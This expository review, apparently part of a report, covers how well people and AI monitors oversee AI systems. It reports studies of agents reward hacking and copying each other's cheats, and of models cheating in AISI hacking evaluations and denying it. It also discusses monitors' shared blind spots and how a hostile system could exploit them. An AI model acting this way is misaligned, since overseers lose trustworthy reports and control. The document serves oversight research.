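If help worsens people's judgment, an organisation could leave them unaided and use their answer only where it is likely to be better than the AI's, which researchers call routing. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models, kinds of help and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination with hindsight, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever source was more accurate on that dataset.

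Routing needs a signal that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and the models' stated confidence did this only moderately well. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right one 73 per cent of the time and Gemini's 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A routing rule can also favour the AI too heavily. With Gemini, one fitted rule chose the AI every time and so missed all 418 corrections that committees could have made.

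The routers' failures were concentrated where oversight matters most. Shi and colleagues compared a router that relied on how consistently each side answered with two versions of one that read the question and chose whom to ask. On the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, all three routers missed the same 59 per cent or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3 or 4 per cent on the other five datasets. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so a router that relied on consistency never consulted the committee, which had the right answer.

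### How far the results can be trusted

The participants were crowd workers, and expert overseers might resist bad advice better. Shi and colleagues also ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so they call their comparisons observational. The groups may have differed in ability as well as in the help they received. This matters most for the robot plans, where only 11 people gave all the unaided answers.

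Each kind of help came from a different model, so a given effect could be due to either the method or the model. The models had web search when they answered the factual and cultural questions alone, but not when they acted as advisers. This may partly explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points. Both models were also much weaker than the best ones available when the study came out.

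Small technical choices had large effects on the results. On the cultural questions, the software at first discarded 25.8 per cent of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the answers given with subtask help. This error, which Shi and colleagues later found, accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtask help on these questions. The fall in accuracy on the models' errors is probably real, because it is large and appears with both kinds of help, but its exact size is uncertain.

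### Help that gives evidence without a verdict

An earlier experiment at Google DeepMind found a form of help that avoided this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters without help.

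Jain and colleagues ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. This worked here because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and people were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences.

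The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table shows how some of the groups did on the 280 hard sentences compared with unaided raters. "No clear change" means the difference could easily be due to chance.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
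| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |

The lower two rows show over-reliance, which Jain and colleagues define as doing worse with wrong advice than with none. Only the quotations raised accuracy when the AI was right (from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent) without lowering it when the AI was wrong (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 without help). The debate also avoided over-reliance, but perhaps only because raters ignored it. It was twice as long as any other form of help, had a single round, and came from a model not trained to argue both sides.

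Quotations may work because they give people information they would otherwise have to search for and leave the judgment to them, much as the source document helped the AI judges in the Hosho experiments. A verdict can replace the person's judgment, which is a loss when that judgment was the independent part of the oversight. It is less clear what the equivalent of a quotation would be when a rater already has the whole transcript of an agent's work. An AI could point to suspicious passages, but its choice of passages would itself be a kind of verdict. Shi and colleagues consider help based on evidence a promising place to start, but they did not test it.

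When the majority of raters who had quotations decided the hard sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. This figure may slightly overstate how much the help improved accuracy. People who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the experiment, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have improved those raters' answers. They also used the same sentences to choose the 62 per cent threshold and to measure the gain.

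Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend this success from fact-checking to 1,886 items that also tested knowledge, reading and detecting deception. The study used more than 420 crowd workers and one model, GPT-5-mini. Excluding questions that were too easy for the model, it scored 68.9 per cent, and a majority vote of unaided people scored 49.9 per cent. The best method of routing items between people and the model scored 0.4 points higher than the model alone, a gain that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones at all.

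Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on items where the model was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was statistically uncertain. Unlike the candidate answers in the study by Shi and colleagues, this help did not clearly reduce the number of corrections, but it did little to increase it.

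Subtasks did not produce this imbalance. They helped with questions that divide naturally, such as those that need several facts from the web, but did not help on any of the three deception datasets. The model tended to split a conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, into subtasks, and never included one for checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to fix this in their later version by having the model state the goal and explain why each subtask mattered. Their raters then showed the imbalance, possibly because the model had filled in so many of the answers.

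In a blog post about the DeepMind work, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues discuss whether oversight will still need people once AI judges are better. They argue that an action accords with human values only if people would endorse it, so people have to confirm that it does. A reader objected that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that somebody would still need human input to know whether the predictions were accurate. This is another instance of the regress of checking, and the real committee can serve as the outside check only if its members haven't taken their answers from the AI whose predictions they are testing.

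### Practice, fatigue and loss of skill

Most of these experiments last an hour or two, but overseers may work with an AI for years. Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, which gives some evidence on the effect of repetition. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. Help that suits beginners can therefore make skilled people less accurate, so an organisation would have to keep testing it.

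Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect long use of AI to have the opposite effect on skill. They argue that companies now build and deploy AI agents in ways that damage people's ability to oversee them, or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They ran no experiment and rely on earlier research, which supports some parts of this claim better than others.

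The best-established findings concern automation in general. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine needs help. She called this an irony of automation. Decades of research have also found that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is known as automation bias, and to stop watching automated systems closely.

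The evidence about AI agents is newer and thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite programmers' reports that supervision was dull and repetitive, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that overseers became worse at catching an agent's errors over months of work. The DeepMind raters improved, but that doesn't rule out such a decline, because they kept practising the task and the worry is about people who stop doing the work themselves.

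Approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues also describe, can set in much sooner, as overloaded reviewers stop reading what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system which asks for approval more often can be less safe, because each harmless request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention. Suppose one system asks five times a day and its requests include 80 per cent of the dangerous actions. An alert reviewer who refuses 90 per cent of those stops 72 per cent of all dangerous actions. If another system asks 300 times a day and includes every dangerous action, a tired reviewer who refuses only half of them stops 50 per cent.

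Fatigue could also affect how developers train later models. If developers treat a user's approval as a sign of success, tired users who approve any fluent plan will reward plans that are easy to skim. Later models may then write more confident summaries with fewer warnings, making careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop. It is plausible, but they do not measure it.

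Developers can carry out some of their remedies, and the organisations that use agents can carry out others. Developers can ask reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or to state what they are assuming when they approve an action. They can also limit what an agent may do without permission, group related actions into one review, and use ordinary software for checks that need no judgment. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have experts regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. They can also make sure the person who approves an action does not benefit from it.

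Recording a judgment before seeing the advice seems especially well suited to preventing the losses measured by Shi and colleagues, who also suggest testing it. The person's independent answer survives even if the advice later changes their mind. But people may dislike tools that protect them from relying too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to prevent over-reliance.

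Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but a search engine only returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise. The second is that better explanations may help, but a tired reader may not study them, and a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better training will make oversight unnecessary, but much of that training depends on ratings from the same people whose judgment is at risk. Their answer to the first objection is the least persuasive, because nobody has yet followed overseers of AI agents long enough to see whether they adapt.

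Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations could check on their own overseers by tracking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, and whether they object less often as the work becomes more complex. They warn that employers could misuse these records to rate staff, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reading carefully. They also mention "guardian agents" that would alert a person whose attention seems to be slipping, but these agents would be AI monitors that somebody would also have to check.

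A more direct test is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses one can then take a break or get more training. Unlike average accuracy, this test measures whether people catch errors, and it would expose a reviewer who approves everything. But planted errors, like the hidden flaws and inserted bugs in the early critique experiments, may differ from the mistakes that an AI makes by itself and then explains convincingly.

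## Whether the monitor and the monitored system make the same mistakes

People who doubt a single check, such as a tired reviewer or an AI monitor, often add a second. Suppose each check misses 20 per cent of an AI system's failures. Together they miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they always miss the same failures. Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes, and the error correlation φ measures where.

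Let *p* be the share of failures that each check misses and *b* the share that both miss. Unrelated checks have *b* = *p*², and checks that always fail together have *b* = *p*. The correlation is how far *b* has moved from *p*² towards *p*:

φ = (*b* − *p*²) / (*p* − *p*²)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

which is 0.04 + 0.16φ when *p* is 20 per cent.

| φ | Failures that both checks miss | Chance that one check misses a failure the other has missed |
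|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.41 | 10.6% | 53% |
| 0.60 | 13.6% | 68% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The two middle values are correlations that Shi and colleagues measured, one between a committee of people and an AI model and the other between two AI models.

Correlation between two checks multiplies the rate of shared misses by more when the checks are good. If each check misses 1 per cent of failures, both miss 1 failure in 10,000 when their misses are unrelated, and about 42 in 10,000 when the correlation (φ) is 0.41.

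The formula uses φ, which researchers usually measure over all of a judge's errors, including false alarms, while an overseer may care mostly about misses. φ is also an average, so two monitors could err independently on ordinary bugs and still overlook the same rare, dangerous behaviour. Most importantly, the formula assumes that failures fall into the shared blind spot as often as they did during measurement. A system that works against its overseers might seek out that blind spot, and both checks would miss every harmful action it took there, even if the blind spot contains only 10.6 per cent of ordinary failures.

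With three or more checks, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the checks miss the same failure. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of failure and three monitors. The first monitor misses kinds 1 and 2, the second misses kinds 1 and 3, and the third misses kinds 1 and 4. Any two monitors then both miss one kind in four, which is what chance predicts, so every φ is zero, but all three miss kind 1. If the third monitor missed kinds 2 and 3 instead, every φ would still be zero, but no kind of failure would get past all three.

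Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail only a little over 2 per cent. No vote among the models could have solved those problems. But 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

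### How alike models are

Accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent. An existing measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

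If the two models actually match on 91 per cent of questions, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this score into a measure called CAPA. Unlike error consistency, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, because a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options is very close to one that splits 49 to 51, even though their top choices differ.

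Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers by 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the Qwen model's 41. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Using a different model as the judge therefore does not remove the bias.

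Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show that a model used as a judge can overrate other models without any favouritism. They used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own were wrong. An overseer weaker than the system it checks would also mark some correct answers as wrong.

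Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On the other, which mostly had ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common.

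More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after controlling for whether models shared a developer or architecture. Goel and colleagues found it when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. They could not establish why. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which differ considerably from monitoring an agent at work.

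### Error correlation among newer models

The trend seems to have continued. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two replies in 400 pairs with known answers. Each judge was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With that correlation and an error rate of 8 per cent, the formula for two checks gives a similar figure, about 7.4 times.

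Hossain and colleagues convert a panel of *n* judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

By this measure, the three strong judges counted as only 1.4 independent ones, while five small models, with an average correlation of 0.20, counted as 2.8. But a majority vote of the strong judges was right 93 per cent of the time, and a vote of the small models only 71 per cent. The measure describes how much separate evidence a panel contributes, but not how good that evidence is.

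The true correlation may be lower than 0.56, because accurate judges all appear to be mistaken wherever the answer key is wrong. If 3 per cent of the key's answers were wrong and the judges made unrelated errors on 5 per cent of pairs, their measured correlation would still be about 0.33. Adding wrong answers to the key hardly changed the correlation among Hossain's weaker judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that a few more wrong answers in the key would make little difference.

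Shared errors can also make a vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

The correlation between models varies widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among a group of models that did worse on those tasks. Anyone relying on two models to differ has to measure the difference on the kind of work the monitor will check.

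### Models that judge their own work

A judge is most like the system it judges when a model judges its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 preferred their own news summaries to those written by people and other models. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing, the models' preference for it grew as their recognition improved.

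A model may prefer its own answer to a rival's for reasons other than favouritism. The answer may be better, or the model may be unable to judge a question that it got wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for the second cause by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. In one test, a small Llama model gave its own inferior answers a 39 per cent chance of being better, only 7 points more than it gave the replacements. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, uncertainty about such questions accounted for an average of 90 per cent of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

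More recent models still rate their own answers highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. Naming the writers reduced the gap by 0.09 places.

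Ansari and colleagues compare rankings of the same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the gap between the rankings. Favouritism could explain it, but so could a mistake that the model makes both when answering and when judging. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will give that dose in its answer and then approve it as a judge. This is as harmful to oversight as favouritism, because the error gets through in both cases.

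Where an action appears in a conversation can add a separate bias. Coding agents often review their work in the same conversation in which they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions that appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and rate the same actions in a fresh conversation, where they appeared in a user's message. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve code written in response to a planted unsafe instruction. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

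A developer who has to use a model to monitor itself can reduce the bias by starting a new conversation, although the shared mistakes remain. The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just taken, and weak or absent with examples from elsewhere. A test that uses a fixed set of examples may therefore make a monitor look better than it will be in use.

### How cheating spreads between agents

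These measurements all concern models that make similar mistakes separately. A model can also adopt another model's mistakes after seeing them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two sources of correlated error and measures them with different statistics. Testing models one at a time can show that they fail on the same items, but not whether one would copy the other's mistakes.

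*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied copying directly. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, usually by making its code return the wrong answer the test expected.

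Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six models, and registered the designs and predictions in advance. Most agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison alone doesn't prove influence, because having a cheating neighbour wasn't random in the later rounds. Other experiments provide better evidence.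 In those, Vaid changed only what agents saw in the record, and the amount of cheating changed with it.

The effect also varied widely. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is unclear how far other kinds of misconduct would spread.

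Vaid did not test whether monitors pick up bad habits from the agents they watch, but one experiment included an AI reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the agents that copied the cheats, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A model can therefore recognise a violation in another agent's work even if it might commit the same one itself. However, the reviewer was in an easier position because it did not have to get any code past the faulty test.

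The reviewer rejected nearly all of the cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it cheated anyway. An honest agent's warning in the team chat helped more, but mainly when the cheat was not already labelled "accepted" in the record. After the warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when it was labelled "accepted".

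A monitor that only flags bad work may therefore not stop other agents from copying it. Removing rejected work from the shared record might help, but Vaid has not tested this. A missed violation can also do more damage than the formula for two checks implies, because the formula treats each failure separately, while one accepted cheat can lead most of a team to cheat.

### Where an independent check can come from

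A model from another developer is the easiest alternative to a copy of the monitored system. It avoids a model's bias towards its own work and probably does not share flaws specific to one company's training, but it reduces ordinary shared mistakes much less. Chen found average correlations of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers on a mixed set of questions. On harder questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the strongest judges.

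Different training data might help more, but none of these studies tested this by training otherwise similar models on separate data. Smaller changes do little. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their random training seed. Different prompt styles made no clear difference on the same benchmark. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which is still an open problem.

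Non-AI checks, such as software tests and proof checkers, do not share a language model's misconceptions, but they have their own faults. Vaid's agents exploited an ordinary software test that contained one wrong answer, and an automatic rule then labelled the cheats as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has also passed tests that the agents cannot see.

An AI often writes the specification for such a check, the formal statement of what a program should do, and the specification can contain the AI's misunderstandings. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a way to expose them, in which models write each specification in two very different formal languages. On one benchmark, when both versions were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 21.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25.2 per cent for two versions in a single language.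 On another, the rates were 5.7 and 10.1 per cent. The gains are modest, but the method doesn't need a different model.

People are less likely than another model to make the same mistakes as the model they monitor, as long as they judge without its advice, but it is hard to get them to check its work at all. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who said that staff had little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. About one model generation earlier, people were still reading the code. Using a copy of the same model instead replaces a fairly independent check with one of the least independent available.

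Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody on the team can explain a piece, work on it would stop until somebody understands it. The audits would keep human judgment available as a separate check, but they would cover only a sample of the work, and the proposal is untested.

### The trade-off in using a weaker trusted model

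A trusted model is trusted in large part because it is weak. A model that cannot carry out a complicated plan is unlikely to deceive its users for long or to work with a stronger system against them. Its mistakes may also differ more from a strong system's mistakes than another strong model's would. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the strong judges and the small ones. But a weak model will also fail to understand some of what it reads.

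We can use the averages from that study to estimate roughly how useful each kind of help is. Suppose a strong judge gets 80 of 1,000 pairs of replies wrong. A second judge looks at the same pairs, and a person reviews every pair on which the two judges disagree.

| Added judge | Accuracy | φ with the strong judge | Errors that reach the person (of 80) | Pairs the person reviews (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
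| Another strong model | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 65 |
| A small model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 348 |

The small model exposes more of the errors despite being much less accurate, because its own errors are nearly unrelated to the strong judge's. But the person has to review more than five times as many pairs with the small model. About one in eight of the reviews it prompts uncovers an error, compared with half of those prompted by the strong model.

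An organisation that does not have the capacity for so many human reviews can have the trusted model score every case for suspicion and have people review only the highest-scoring ones. The trusted model then never has to make the final decision. This suits harm that a person would recognise at once but that is hard to find in a huge volume of work.

Using a weaker, trusted model to choose which cases people review works poorly for harm that only an expert would recognise. The model may give such a case a low score, and then nobody reviews it. This will happen more often as AI systems improve, unless the trusted model improves too. But users trust this model because it is weak, so they have less reason to trust a stronger one, and its mistakes may come to resemble those of the system it watches. People can estimate how much the trusted model misses by also reviewing a random sample of low-scoring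 cases, although the sample can miss a rare disaster.

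## AI monitors in use

AI companies already have AI systems read their agents' work and pass a small part of it to people. Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from the companies themselves. A few outside bodies have added to it, mainly the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### From a million actions to a few hundred alerts

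Monitoring systems usually have layers. A cheap filter checks everything, a stronger and more expensive model checks what the filter flags, and people see only what the stronger model also flags. In February, Apollo Research, which studies misbehaviour in AI models, launched Watcher, a tool that works this way. According to Inc. Russia, Watcher checks a coding agent's next action before the agent takes it. A fast general filter passes suspicious actions to a more specialised check, which can ask a person to confirm the action or block it automatically.

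The layers are necessary because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The filter then raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert took five minutes to review, people would need 841 hours to review them all. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

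Suppose a stronger model then rereads everything the filter flags, recognising 90 per cent of the harmful actions it sees and dismissing 95 per cent of the false alarms. The last row of the table is for a more sensitive filter, which catches 99 per cent of harmful actions but wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that reach a person (of 100) | False alarms that reach a person | Review time |
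|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 90 | 9,999 | 841 hours |
| Filter, then stronger model | 81 | 500 | 48 hours |
| More sensitive filter, then stronger model | 89 | 2,500 | 216 hours |

The stronger model saves 94 per cent of the review time but misses nine more harmful actions. The sensitive filter recovers eight of those nine. It can raise many false alarms because a machine reads them first, and no later step can catch an action that it lets through. The table's figures also depend on the stronger model doing equally well on everything it receives. If it flags the same harmless actions as the filter, it will dismiss fewer false alarms.

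Even in the second row, reviewers see about six false alarms for every real one, which can cause the same fatigue as constant requests for approval. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026), Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that reviewers often need knowledge of the field to judge an agent's decision. A bank's reviewer, for example, may have to decide whether an agent turned a client away for a defensible reason or a discriminatory one.

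### What monitoring costs

Anthropic has published the clearest figures on how much computing power monitoring takes, though for a different kind of monitor. Its classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more computing power. This version also judges each reply together with the surrounding conversation, because examining outputs in isolation had left weaknesses in the earlier version, much as AI judges did poorly without the source document.

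Srikumar and Nguyen report that these changes cut the extra computing from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the more demanding check still uses as much computing per exchange as the old system did, it can run on at most about 4 per cent of the traffic.

Part of the saving comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. Anthropic found that probes work well as the first of two stages, but cautioned that they need more testing against attackers who adapt to them. The figures show that layered monitoring can be cheap, but they don't measure the cost of monitoring agents, whose records can run to millions of tokens, or how well it would catch a model that was itself working against its overseers.

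Storing the records can also be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen think it is impractical for a bank to keep every reasoning step and every exchange between agents, and the data is often held by several companies that do not share it. They recommend recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes uses most heavily. They cite network engineers who log one data packet in 1,000. Sampling this way works for problems that recur but, like the spot checks on Ashby's thermostat, would almost certainly miss a single disastrous action.

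### What developers say about their own monitors

Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring the agents that work inside the company. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) explain that the plan treats each agent as a possible insider threat. Trusted models review the agents' reasoning, plans and actions, and the safeguards become stricter as models improve. The better a model is at avoiding detection, the less its monitors can rely on what it writes. Delayed review is enough for minor, reversible actions, but if an agent could do serious harm, the monitor has to block dangerous actions before they happen.

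The company has built a prototype that reviews coding agents' work after the fact and refers its findings to people. It has analysed a million tasks. Shah and Flynn report that most flagged events came from an agent that misunderstood its instructions or was too eager to finish the job, rather than from hostile intent. This is useful for understanding ordinary failures, but it is weak evidence of how common hostile intent is. An agent that meant harm would try to avoid being flagged, so the alerts may underrepresent such agents.

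*Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), an article in Axios, reports the computer scientist Dawn Song's objection that monitoring AI with AI fails if the monitor protects the AI it is monitoring. DeepMind's answer is to use trusted models as monitors, but the models people have most reason to trust are usually the weaker ones.

DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage (the share of activity the monitors read), recall (the share of misbehaviour in that activity that they catch) and time to response. A monitor with 80 per cent coverage and 90 per cent recall catches 72 per cent of misbehaviour if the misbehaviour is spread evenly across all activity, but none if it all happens in the activity the monitor doesn't read.

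OpenAI says that by July 2026 its monitors were reading the reasoning of agents in many of its largest training runs and in "a significant majority" of its staff's use of coding agents. This describes the monitors' coverage but does not show how much misbehaviour they caught. Within weeks, the remaining gaps in coverage proved very important.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now do what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools that make agents' activity visible.

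Anthropic reports that the share of its agent sessions devoted to managing and checking agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. Because these sessions themselves use agents, people seem to be doing part of the checking with AI. Anthropic was studying itself, and it uses AI unusually heavily. The figures also measure effort, so a team could spend twice as long on checking and still catch a smaller share of mistakes if its agents' output had grown faster.

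People outside these companies also shift from approving each step to letting an agent run and interrupting it when something looks wrong, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's data. The share of sessions in which they approve everything automatically rises from 20 per cent to more than 40. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Good monitoring becomes more important with this approach, because interrupting works only if the person notices the problem in time.

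### How people check a monitor

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* is one of the more open accounts of checking a monitor. AISI tests AI models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system, within set rules. It used a language model to look for runs that broke those rules. This monitor reads all of a model's reasoning and actions in a run, and labels both individual actions and the run as a whole.

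AISI's staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much it missed. Every model in the analysis sometimes attempted to cheat. AISI presents the rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

This is a sensible way to check an amplifier, because people can learn something about the monitor's work on all the runs by reading only a limited set closely. But the test covers only the kinds of cheating that people found. If they found 200 cases and the monitor caught 180, its recall would appear to be 90 per cent. If there were another 100 cases too subtle for people to find, and the monitor caught only 30 of those, its true recall would be 70 per cent. Calling the counts a lower bound allows for such misses, but it also assumes that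 few of the detected cases are false alarms, which is why the revisions mattered.

AISI also has people review the transcripts for the capability results it publishes. It knows of no model that cheated successfully in those results, but acknowledges that it wouldn't know about cheating that nobody caught.

Asking the models whether they had cheated did not work as a substitute for monitoring. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

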